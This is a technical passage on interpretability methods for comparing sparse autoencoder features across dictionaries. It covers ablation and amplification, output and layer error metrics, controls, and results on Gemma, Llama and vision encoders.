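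The later layers also make the full effect depend on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* explains that ablating a feature always subtracts some multiple of the same decoder direction, but how the attention and feedforward layers respond to that change depends on the context. The same direct effect can therefore correspond to many full effects.

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared each feature's direct effect on the logits with the effect of ablating it, using Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each feature, Noël calculated how widely the direct effect varies across the vocabulary, which ignores any shift shared by all tokens, and correlated this with the KL divergence that ablation caused. The rank correlation was 0.36 at layer 5 and 0.34 at layer 12, but only 0.03 at layer 19 and 0.15 at layer 24. We would expect the direct effect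 to predict the effect of ablation better in late layers, where less computation remains, and Noël has no explanation for the opposite result. The correlations are too low for the direct effect to replace an ablation.

The full effect can also reach later tokens, because attention carries information forward. Three tokens after the ablated one, the KL divergence was 38% of its value at the ablated token for layer 5 and 2% for layer 24. Measuring only at the ablated token therefore misses more of the effect in early layers. Gao and colleagues avoid this by recording the logit changes over 16 tokens.

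### Testing the tokens that the weights predict

The direct effect may still identify which tokens a feature promotes. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They looked for features whose scores are concentrated on few tokens and whose ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models and a fifth of those in Llama met all three criteria. In Llama, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to over half in the last.

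They then ablated up to 100 of these features in each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama 3.1 8B. They removed each feature at the token where it was most active in its top example text, and recorded how much the logit of its highest-scoring token changed. As a control, they removed a feature that failed all three criteria but came from the same layer, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

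| Median across features, range over layers | Selected features | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change in the predicted token's logit | 0.8 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| KL divergence over the whole vocabulary | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.0001 to 0.005 |

The selected feature moved the logit more than its control in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This is good evidence that the weights identify tokens that these features affect. But Liu and Deng matched the controls only on the length of the decoder direction, and the size of the intervention also depends on the feature's code. They measured each selected feature where that feature was most active, while its control only had to be active there, so part of the gap may come from subtracting a larger contribution. They also chose the token to suit the selected feature, and they recorded absolute changes, so they did not check whether removing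 the feature lowers the predicted logit.

Some features act mainly through later layers rather than directly on the output logits. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next attention layer to find features likely to control which earlier tokens it reads from. Removing one of these features changed the attention pattern of the chosen head by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.0017 for the controls. Such a feature may have no coherent list of promoted tokens, so comparing direct effects on the logits would give little information about its function.

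### What each measure detects

The simplest measure is the logit difference between two chosen answers. In a sentence where John gives something to Mary, researchers might subtract the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" at the point where the recipient's name comes next. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves this difference unchanged, so the logits need no centring. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the fraction by which an intervention reduces the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations from one prompt into another, favours logit difference when measures disagree. However, two features can change the logit difference equally while having opposite effects on all other tokens.

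Probabilities can lead to different conclusions from logits. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the last token of the fact's subject appeared more important when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference. Probabilities can also hide the effect of a feature that suppresses a token, because a probability already near zero can barely fall.

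The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. If $p_i$ is the original probability of token *i* and $\Delta_i$ is the change in its logit, the divergence between the original and edited outputs is

$$\text{KL} = \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{\Delta_i} - \sum_i p_i\, \Delta_i \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(\Delta)$$

The approximation holds for small changes in the logits. A shift common to all logits adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. The variance weights each token by its original probability, so small changes to the logits of unlikely tokens contribute little to it.

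Suppose the five tokens in the example start with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Removing A gives a KL divergence of 0.47 from the original output, and removing B gives 0.42. Two features can have similar divergences without having similar effects. For example, lowering only token 3's logit by 1 gives 0.035, and so does lowering only token 4's logit by 1. To compare two features by KL, we have to calculate the divergence between the two edited outputs, which is about 0.02 for A and B.

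Next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next, so the change in loss depends on which token that is. If token 1 comes next, removing A or B raises the loss by 1.32. If token 2 comes next, removing A raises it by 0.32 and removing B lowers it by 0.08. Averaging the change over a long text shows how much a feature helps prediction, but increases and decreases can cancel. Signed changes in probability can also cancel, since ablation made the model's top token more likely in 46% of Noël's measurements.

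Loss also needs to be measured on a meaningful scale. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, the SAE avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss that zeroing the activations would cause, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

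Cosine and output error compare the two logit-change vectors directly. They are related in the same way as the measures of contributions in Li's formula. If *s* is the length of the second vector divided by the length of the first, then

$$\text{output error} = 1 + s^2 - 2\,s\cos\theta$$

In the example, *s* is 0.85. For a given cosine, the output error is lowest when *s* equals the cosine, and that minimum is $1 - \cos^2\theta$. So a pair can meet Li's tolerance of 0.25 only if its cosine is at least 0.87. A high cosine does not guarantee a low error, because the effects can still differ in size.

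| Measure | Result for A and B | Direction | Size | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, token 1 minus token 2 | −1.0 and −1.4 | Between the two tokens | Between the two tokens | Changes to all other tokens |
| KL from the original output | 0.47 and 0.42 | No | Yes | Which tokens changed |
| Change in loss, if token 1 comes next | 1.32 and 1.32 | For the next token | For the next token | How the other tokens share the rest |
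| Cosine | 0.96 | Yes | No | Differences in strength |
| Output error | 0.09 | Yes | Yes | Whether direction or size causes the error |

Cosine and output error give every token equal weight, so two features can measure as very different because of their effects on thousands of tokens the model would never produce. Also reporting the KL divergence between the two edited outputs shows whether the difference matters for the model's predictions.

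These comparisons need a full logit vector, which takes a lot of storage for a large vocabulary. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* avoids this by storing the change in the vector just before the unembedding. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are two such changes and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the dot product of the logit changes is $\delta_A^\top W_U^\top W_U\, \delta_B$. The product $W_U^\top W_U$ needs calculating only once. Subtracting the mean row of $W_U$ from every row beforehand also gives each vector of logit changes a mean of zero.

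### How many tokens a feature affects

Gao and colleagues also measured how concentrated each effect is. They join the centred logit changes from all 16 positions into one vector and calculate

$$\left(\frac{\sum_i |\Delta_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}}\right)^2$$

which acts as an effective number of affected tokens. If *n* logits change by equal amounts and the rest do not change, it equals *n*. For A in the example it is 3.5² / 5.25, or 2.3. For B it is 2.4, but without centring the shifted version of B would score 4.6 out of a possible 5.

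In GPT-2 small, the effective number of logits changed by ablating an SAE feature was 10–14% of the vocabulary. For a single coordinate of the residual stream, it was 60%, close to the 64% expected of random vectors. Effects became more concentrated as *k* rose, until the trend reversed at *k* = 512, not far below the residual stream's 768 coordinates. Feature effects are therefore sparse compared with those of single coordinates, but 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens, so a list of the ten most affected tokens leaves out much of the effect. The measure also can't show that two features are equivalent, because they could affect the same number of tokens without affecting the same ones.

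### Two meanings of robustness

Researchers can call a result robust in two senses. The model's output is robust to losing a feature if it barely changes when we remove that feature. A measured effect is robust if we find it again on other prompts, at other positions, at other strengths or in other dictionaries.

We can measure robustness to removal by the KL divergence or the length of the centred logit change. Either is hard to interpret without knowing how much we removed. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's features with equally rare features of an untrained, random one. The trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones by raw KL, but 1.69 times the effect after dividing each KL by the length of the contribution removed. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same features and data.

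Raw KL shows how much the output depends on the feature as the model normally uses it, while KL divided by the contribution's length is closer to a sensitivity per unit of change. Dividing by length does not fully remove the influence of size, because for small changes KL grows with the square of the logit change. Doubling a contribution therefore roughly quadruples the KL and still doubles the ratio. Dividing by the squared length would correct for this as long as the later layers respond roughly linearly.

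For persistence across prompts, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* takes the average cosine between a feature's logit changes on every pair of prompts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j)$$

A value of 1 means that the effect has the same direction on all *n* prompts. Low values are ambiguous. For example, if the effect has one direction on two prompts and the exact opposite direction on two others, *C* is −1/3, even though all four effects lie along one line. The study found that few features had a single consistent direction.

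The same average works across token positions. To check whether an effect persists across strengths, we can remove half of a feature's contribution, double the resulting logit change, and calculate the output error between this doubled change and the change from full removal. The error is zero if the effect grows in proportion to the amount removed. The natural measure across dictionaries is the output error between matched features.

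Each measurement also has sampling noise, which limits how well anything else can predict it. Li estimated this limit for vision encoders by dividing the test images into two halves and checking how often a pair of features got the same result on both. At layer 6 of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the results agreed for 98.9% of pairs. A rule based on decoder and encoder cosines, which takes less compute, matched the results on the halves 97.7% of the time, close to this limit. But only about 12% of pairs passed the test at that layer, so always predicting failure would have been right about 88% of the time.

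Split-half agreement is also only a practical ceiling, which a perfect predictor could exceed. Two noisy verdicts disagree when exactly one is wrong, while a perfect predictor disagrees with a verdict only when that verdict is wrong. If the errors on the two halves were independent and the halves agreed 98.9% of the time, a perfect predictor could reach about 99.5%.

### Choosing where to measure

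Researchers often measure a feature's effect at the token where its code is highest. That token can differ between two dictionaries, even for the same feature, so any difference between the measured effects may come from the surrounding text.

Noël tested this with six TopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and six more on layer 12 of Gemma 3 1B. The six SAEs for each model started from the same random weights, so that the same number could identify a feature in all six dictionaries. One SAE was the baseline, and each of the others differed from it in one training choice. Two kept their decoder directions close to the random start, one had a lower learning rate, one had half as many active features per token, and one was trained on the same text in a different order.

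In Gemma 2 2B, two dictionaries selected the same top token for a feature only 13.9% of the time. Picking at random from the tokens where the feature was active would give 3.5%. Agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% when the amount of text increased sixteenfold, because more text added more candidate tokens.

Noël then measured each feature's effect by KL at up to six tokens, in two ways. Each dictionary either used the tokens where its own codes were highest or used a common set on which the feature was active in all six. The key quantity is the interaction between feature and dictionary, meaning the share of variance that comes from particular features having unusually large or small effects in particular dictionaries. A related score, the generalizability coefficient, estimates how well the ranking of features would hold up in another set of dictionaries:

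$$E\rho^2 = \frac{v_{\text{feature}}}{v_{\text{feature}} + v_{\text{interaction}} + v_{\text{residual}}/n}$$

where each *v* is a variance and *n* is the number of dictionaries.

| Model | Features | Tokens used | Interaction, share of variance | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | Each dictionary's own | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | Common | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | Each dictionary's own | 11.9% | 0.634 |
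| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | Common | 2.4% | 0.767 |

Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries disappeared once they used the same tokens. The higher generalizability follows from the smaller interaction, so it is not separate evidence. In an earlier analysis of Gemma 2 2B, differences between tokens for the same feature and dictionary accounted for 67.4% of the variance, more than features, dictionaries and their interaction combined.

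In an earlier version of the paper, Noël used each dictionary to select its own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature. Noël withdrew that claim after controlling for position. Noël also checked five papers that ablate single features and found that only one reported where it measured the effect, which was at a single hand-picked token.

The size of the correction is less certain for Gemma 3 1B. With a different rule for choosing common tokens, the interaction there fell only to 6.3%, and the gain in generalizability was no longer distinguishable from zero. The controlled comparison also excludes features with too few common tokens, and these features are the most likely to be sensitive to position. The SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens, far fewer than most released dictionaries.

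The underlying problem appears in released dictionaries. Noël matched features between six Gemma Scope SAEs and found that matched features shared a top token 30% to 48% of the time, depending on the pair of SAEs. Even among matches with a decoder cosine above 0.9, the rate was only about 60%. Noël did not test the correction on these SAEs, arguing that no public collection has a shared starting point. But Gemma Scope's SAEs reportedly share a seed, so those of equal width might allow the test.

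Tokens where both features are active are right for comparing what the features do, but measuring only there can hide a difference in when they are active. The two apostrophe features with the same decoder direction, for example, are never active on the same token, so they can't be compared this way. If they overlapped on just a few tokens, measuring only those could make them look identical. A test of equivalence should therefore include every token where either feature is active and count an inactive feature's effect as zero. Li's output error does this by summing the differences over every token in the test images.

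## Comparing features by removing them

To compare two matched features by ablation, we remove each one separately and check whether the output changes in nearly the same way. The two runs should differ only in which feature is missing, and whether they do depends on how we make the edit.

### The procedure

Take feature *i* of one SAE and its match *j* in another SAE trained on the same layer.

1. Run the model up to that layer and store the activation vector *x* of every token.
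2. Encode each vector with the first SAE to get the code $z_i$, and multiply it by the decoder direction to get the contribution $z_i d_i$. If the SAE works on rescaled activations, convert the contribution back to the model's own units.
3. Subtract the contribution from the original vector, which leaves $x - z_i d_i$.
4. Run the later layers on the edited vectors and subtract the output of the unedited model. In a language model this gives a vector of logit changes at each token, which we then centre.
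5. Go back to the stored vectors and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the second SAE, using its own code $z'_j$ and direction $d'_j$.
6. Calculate the output error between the two changes, summed over all tokens.

Step 3 leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. In the earlier two-coordinate example, *x* is (3, 4.2) and feature 3 contributes (3.096, 4.128). Subtracting the contribution leaves (−0.096, 0.072), which is the part of *x* that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If we instead removed feature 3 from the reconstruction, the later layers would receive (0, 0) and lose the error as well. Two SAEs trained from different seeds make different errors, so two identical features could appear to have different effects if we removed them from the reconstructions.

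The other features keep their original codes. If we encoded the edited vector again, the codes of features with similar encoder rows would change too, and in a TopK SAE the next feature in the ranking could become active. We would then be measuring the SAE's response to the edit as well as the model's.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

The procedure above is zero ablation, because it sets the feature's code to zero. Mean ablation sets the code to its average over some text, so it removes only the feature's variation around that average.

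Researchers developed both methods for larger components such as attention heads, where the choice of method can matter a great deal. A head almost never outputs exactly zero, so zeroing it gives the later layers an input unlike anything they received in training. The model's output may then change because that input is unusual, not because the head's information is missing. A head that looks essential under zero ablation can therefore look unimportant under mean ablation.

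Most SAE features are zero on most tokens, so zero ablation and mean ablation are almost the same edit, provided that the mean comes from ordinary text and not from passages selected because they activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, with an average code of 5 when active. Its overall mean is 0.05, so on a token with a code of 5, zero ablation removes 5 units and mean ablation removes 4.95. Mean ablation also adds 0.05 units on the 99% of tokens where the feature is inactive.

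The methods can disagree completely about a feature that is active nearly everywhere. Suppose two features share a decoder direction and have these codes on four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Squared size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by zero ablation, first feature | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 404 |
| Removed by zero ablation, second feature | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 404 |
| Removed by mean ablation, first feature | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
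| Removed by mean ablation, second feature | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The squared difference between the two features' edits is 8 under both methods. Divided by the squared size of the first edit, it is 8/404, or 0.02, under zero ablation and 8/4, or 2, under mean ablation. The features' average contributions are nearly the same, so removing either feature entirely has about the same result, but their variation around those averages is unrelated. For features this dense, it makes sense to report both results.

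### An output test on vision encoders

Li applied the zero-ablation procedure to vision encoders, so none of the pass rates below come from language models. The encoders are DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP, a model trained to pair images with text. A vision encoder cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector, or token, for each one. The SAEs and the ablation therefore work as described above, but the output is all the token vectors after the last layer instead of logits.

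For each combination of encoder, layer and SAE width, Li trained five SAEs on 4,000 images. Each SAE's seed determined both its starting weights and the order of its training tokens, so these runs differ more than those in studies that keep the order constant. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder directions to find each feature's match in each of the other four SAEs. This gives 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per combination. A pair passes if its output error on 500 new images is at most 0.25.

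| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Features active per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Share passing with a tolerance of 0.1 | 7.5% | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| Share passing with a tolerance of 0.5 | 16.3% | 46.3% | 74.9% |
| Close matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
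| Close matches that pass | 304 (59%) | 1,057 (79%) | 1,790 (89%) |

A close match here is a pair of features whose decoder and encoder cosine similarities both exceed 0.7, the cutoff Paulo and Belrose used to count shared features. Every pair that passed was a close match, but many close matches failed, including 208 of 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. Counting close matches at that layer would therefore overstate the number of features with the same effect by about two thirds.

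Most of the variation between settings comes from the share of pairs that are close matches, which ranges from 20% to 79%. The pass rate among close matches varies less, from 59% to 89%. Li also had a development setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the number of features raised this to 70%, while changing the encoder to SigLIP hardly affected it. Moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%, but the SAEs at that layer were also by far the densest, with 9% of their features active on an average token, so the low pass rate may reflect weak sparsity more than the layer's position.

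The counts were similar in repeat tests. On another 500 images, 316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed, and a second sample of features gave 298, 994 and 1,812. The results also barely changed when Li compared only the single vector that each encoder produces for a whole image.

The same features tended to pass with every seed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If each pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, we would expect about 0.1 such features. In the other two settings, 211 and 368 features passed with all four, compared with about 19 and 153 expected under independence. So a feature that passes with its match in one SAE is much more likely than average to pass with its match in another.

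Li chose the tolerance of 0.25 before measuring these settings, and the settings rank in the same order at the two other tolerances. Li also planned to check whether features that pass keep their meaning across seeds by naming them after the labelled objects that activate them. Over 90% of the features matched no object category well enough to get a name, so this remains untested.

### What the controls rule out

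A pass is informative only if unrelated features would fail. Li tested four kinds of pairs that should fail.

| Control | How Li builds the second feature | Pairs that pass | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decoder directions | From an SAE that learns encoder rows and biases but keeps its random starting directions | 0 of 3,200 in each setting | Any dictionary fitted to the layer would do |
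| Gaussian tokens | From an SAE trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the layer's tokens | 0 of 2,560 for SigLIP, 1 of 2,560 for DINOv2 layer 11 | The matches follow from the covariance alone |
| Permuted matches | By giving each feature the match of another feature | 0 of 1,536 in each setting | Any two trained features have similar effects |
| Shuffled encoder rows | From a copy of the same SAE with each encoder row and bias moved to another feature | 0 of 640 in each setting | Sharing a direction is enough |

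As a check in the other direction, Li reordered and rescaled the features of each SAE without changing their contributions. All 640 of these pairs passed in each setting, so the procedure treats features that differ only in numbering and scale as equivalent.

The random-direction control is less demanding than one might expect from its 3,200 pairs. These encoders have 768 coordinates, and the closest of 6,144 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with any given direction, so a pass is almost impossible. The control shows that a trained encoder can't compensate for wrong directions, but it doesn't test pairs that are nearly good enough. The random-direction SAEs also had more active features and worse reconstructions than the normal ones.

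Two SAEs might agree only because both pick up the strongest directions in the data, which PCA finds from the covariance alone. To test this, Li trained SAEs on Gaussian tokens, which are random vectors with the same covariance as the data. If covariance explained the agreement, these SAEs should contain many of the same features. Only one pair passed, so covariance explains very little of the agreement in the two settings where Li ran this control. Li did not run it for layer 6 of DINOv2.

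Permuting the matches leaves the trained SAEs unchanged, including their density and reconstruction quality. This control was added after the main results were known, but it rules out the possibility, left open by the other controls, that removing almost any learned feature disturbs the encoder in a similar way. For the same 128 features per setting, the correct matches produced 54, 230 and 356 passes out of 512.

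The shuffled copies are most relevant to earlier work on matching, because they would pass any test based on decoder directions alone. A harder control would pair each feature with its second-best match, which may be similar in both direction and activity. That would show how well the test distinguishes the right counterpart from a similar feature.

Controls like these are also useful for measures of direction. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every stability score with random dictionaries' score on the same measure, because a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce.

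### The error at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every feature takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know what we can predict without them. The layer error is the quantity in Li's earlier formula: the output error with the two contributions in place of their effects on the output. Write $z_t$ and $z'_t$ for the two features' codes on token *t*, and $d$ and $d'$ for their unit-length decoder directions. Expanding the square gives

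$$\frac{\sum_t \lVert z'_t d' - z_t d \rVert^2}{\sum_t z_t^2} = \frac{\sum_t z_t^2 + \sum_t z_t'^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d')\sum_t z_t z'_t}{\sum_t z_t^2}$$

The dot product $d \cdot d'$ is the decoder cosine *c*. With *r* for the ratio of code sizes and ρ for the code cosine, $\sum_t z_t'^2 = r^2 \sum_t z_t^2$ and $\sum_t z_t z'_t = \rho\, r \sum_t z_t^2$. Substituting these and completing the square gives

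$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho = (r - c\rho)^2 + 1 - (c\rho)^2$$

As with the output error, the minimum is one minus a squared cosine, here $1 - (c\rho)^2$, and it occurs when *r* = *c*ρ. A pair can therefore meet the tolerance of 0.25 only if *c*ρ is at least 0.866. If *c*ρ is lower, adjusting the second feature's strength cannot bring the pair within the tolerance at this layer. Even when *c*ρ is high enough, *r* must also be close enough to it. For example, when *c*ρ is 0.9, *r* must lie between about 0.66 and 1.14.

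Suppose a pair has *c* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.9. With ρ = 0.80, the layer error is 1 + 0.81 − 1.8 × 0.76 = 0.44, and the pair fails. Rescaling the second feature could lower the error only to 0.42. With ρ = 0.97, the error is 1 + 0.81 − 1.8 × 0.9215 = 0.15, and the pair passes. The directions and strengths are the same in both cases, so the difference in error comes entirely from how the codes are distributed over tokens.

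Ordinary similarity thresholds are too low for this purpose because *c* and ρ are multiplied. If the two are equal, each must be at least 0.93. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is too low even when the codes are identical, so we should expect many close matches to fail.

Li tested how well the layer error predicts whether a pair passes the output test. A rule that predicts a pass when the layer error is at most 0.25 was wrong for 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings. The earlier rule based on decoder and encoder cosines, with thresholds of 0.96 and 0.71, was wrong for 57, 66 and 86 pairs, mostly because it rejected pairs that pass. Li chose those thresholds in advance but added the layer error after seeing the results. The layer error was also the better predictor on new images and on the second sample of features.

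Most of the predictive power seems to come from the codes. On new images, the code cosine alone was wrong for 41, 57 and 45 pairs, compared with 42, 27 and 28 for the full layer error with a threshold of 0.246, which Li fitted on the development setting. The ratio of code sizes alone was wrong for hundreds of pairs in every setting. Direction may still matter, because the pairs had already been matched by direction, which leaves less for *c* to add.

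The layer error is also much faster to compute. With the activations at layer 6 of DINOv2 already available, it took 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. Li suggests screening pairs by layer error and running the output test on those whose effect on the final output matters.

### Why later layers can change the verdict

The later layers don't treat all differences at the edited layer equally. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out the case where the layers act as a fixed linear map. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Removing a feature with code *z* then changes the output by $-z J d$, and the cosine between two features' effects, pooled over all tokens, is

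$$\rho \cdot \cos(Jd,\, Jd')$$

The code cosine stays the same, but the angle between the directions after the map replaces the original angle. The map can make two perpendicular directions identical or move two close directions apart.

This can change the verdict on a pair. The pair with *c* = 0.95, *r* = 0.9 and ρ = 0.97 has a layer error of 0.15. We can write its first and second directions as (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31). If the later layers pass on the first coordinate unchanged and double the second, the output error is 0.39, and the pair fails. If they ignore the second coordinate, the output error falls to 0.07.

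For the pair with ρ = 0.80, no fixed linear map *J* can raise the cosine of the effects above 0.80, so the output error is at least 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. This explains why a low code cosine is a reliable sign of failure.

In a real model, *J* also varies from token to token, so tokens where the output is more sensitive to the features count for more. If two features agree on those tokens and differ mainly where the output hardly responds, their effects can be more similar than ρ suggests. In other cases, their effects can be less similar than ρ suggests. Because the layers are nonlinear, the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the contribution gets larger. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a limit on this error, but only for later layers that are smooth enough.

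Li looked for pairs on which the layer error and the output test consistently disagree. Of the 7,680 pairs in the three settings, eight showed a disagreement in the same direction on every half of two image sets. One of these disagreements still met Li's strict criterion for persistence on a third image set. This pair, at layer 11 of DINOv2, had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45. The two effects were almost the same size, so the later computation must have increased the angle between them. The cosine implied by Li's figures drops from about 0.92 at the edited layer to 0.79 at the output. Most of the change happened in the encoder's one remaining block, since the error had already reached 0.41 before the final normalisation.

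Such cases are rare in this experiment, but two of its three settings had only one block left to run after the edit. The rank correlation between layer error and output error was 0.98 in those two settings and 0.86 in the third, layer 6 of DINOv2, which had six blocks left. Layer error may therefore be a weaker guide to output error for early layers of large language models, where the edit passes through dozens of layers.

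### Replacing one feature with several

When a pair fails, the second SAE may still spread the feature's function over several features. Li tested this by ablating several features of the second SAE together. Greedy selection adds features one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that brings the combined contribution closest to the original. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the contributions of all features in the second SAE, with a small penalty on large weights.

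| Pairs that pass | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Greedy selection, up to eight features | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Ridge regression on all features | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Neither method changes the results much. Among pairs that were not close matches, even ridge regression produced only 2 passes out of 2,048, 4 out of 1,222 and 11 out of 544. If most failures came from one feature splitting neatly into a few others, greedy selection should have found many more replacements. But the SAEs in each setting had equal width, and splitting is more likely when the second dictionary is wider.

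Greedy selection is also limited because it can't rescale features. By the layer-error formula, adding a first feature reduces the error only if *r* is less than 2*c*ρ, so a strongly active feature with partial overlap increases it. In the same three settings, greedy selection added no features for 1,953, 1,088 and 466 of the pairs that were not close matches.

Ridge regression can rescale features, but it uses the same weights on every token, which is also restrictive. In the earlier circle example, one dictionary has four directions at right angles and the other has the same four turned by 45 degrees. If every encoder row equals its decoder direction and all biases are zero, both dictionaries reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. A feature and its nearest counterpart have a layer error of 0.93. The best weighted sum of all four turned features still has an error of 0.43, because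 the right weights depend on where the point lies. But removing all four features of one dictionary makes exactly the same edit as removing all four of the other. A failure under ridge regression therefore shows only that no fixed weighted sum of the second dictionary's features reproduces this one feature, not that the second dictionary is missing anything.

### The evidence from language models

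The closest language-model counterpart to Li's test is *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders* (2026), an anonymous submission to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it compares several ways of matching features across seeds, including cosine similarity and optimal transport, and evaluates the matches by their ablation effects and substitution tests. They do not report its results.

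A substitution test replaces a feature's contribution with its match's, so the activation becomes $x - z d + z' d'$. If the match is good, the output should hardly change. When the later layers are linear, this change is the same size as the difference between the two features' ablation effects. Dividing its squared size by the squared size of the first feature's ablation effect then gives the output error. In a nonlinear model, the substitution and ablation tests can disagree. One advantage of substitution is that a good match keeps the activation close to its normal value. The replacement experiment by Cao and colleagues was a substitution test between layers rather than seeds.

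We therefore have no language-model figure to compare with the 12% to 70% that Li found. We also don't know whether the share would rise in later layers, or whether optimal transport would find counterparts whose effects agree better than those found by cosine.

The layer-error formula applies to any SAE whose decoder directions have length one, so it allows a rough estimate. Lim and colleagues found that features matched across seeds in Pythia-70m had a median code correlation of 0.90. For rarely active features, this correlation nearly equals ρ. At the median, a pair would need a cosine *c* of at least 0.96 to pass at the edited layer, far above the 0.7 that Lim and colleagues required for a match. The half of matched features with lower correlations would need an even higher cosine. Many features that count as stable by their direction would probably fail at a tolerance of 0.25, although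 the later layers could change some of those results.

Two experiments on language models used SAEs trained from different seeds and ablated features, but did not compare matched pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it had a close counterpart in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They then removed sets of features from one SAE's reconstruction and ran the model on what remained. Removing stable features raised the prediction loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18% compared with 0.44%), but removing four times as many should more than offset that. So unstable features seem to matter less individually in this model, though their smaller codes may explain part of the gap.

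A feature can also recur across seeds without having the causal role that researchers attribute to it. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo studied Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary jointly for two models, to find features specific to one version. These features were reproducible across seeds, but in 100 paired ablations, removing them did not affect the task detectably more than a random control of matched magnitude. A small effect could have gone undetected in a sample of that size.

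## Comparing features by strengthening them

Researchers amplify features mainly to steer a model, or push its output towards a concept. Templeton and colleagues reported that their features could steer Claude 3 Sonnet in ways that fit the features' interpretations. We can amplify a feature and its match in another dictionary separately, then compare the logit changes to see whether the two steer the model in the same way. Amplification requires choosing a strength, and Li used ablation to avoid that choice.

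### Three ways to amplify

Let *z* be a feature's code on a token, *d* its unit-length decoder direction, and *M* its highest code on some reference text. The three edits below leave the other features' contributions and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged.

| Method | Vector added to the activation | Tokens it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the code by *m* | $(m-1)\,z\,d$ | Those where the feature is active |
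| Clamp the code to κ times its maximum | $(\kappa M - z)\,d$ | All except those where the code is already κ*M* |
| Add a fixed vector of length α | $\alpha\, d$ | All, by the same amount |

Multiplication tests how the model responds when the feature is stronger where it already occurs. Doubling the code adds the vector that ablation would subtract. Clamping tests how the model responds when the feature is strongly active throughout a text, even where it would normally be inactive. With κ = 1, the token where the feature reaches its maximum does not change, and the tokens where the feature is inactive change most. Adding a fixed vector tests how the model responds to a direction and doesn't require the encoder. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, used a variant in which α is a multiple of the feature's maximum code.

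The method matters a lot when comparing the invented apostrophe features A and B. They share a decoder direction, but A has a code of 2 on two of the four tokens and B has a code of 2 on the other two.

| Edit | Units added for A | Units added for B | Error at the edited layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the code | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 2 |
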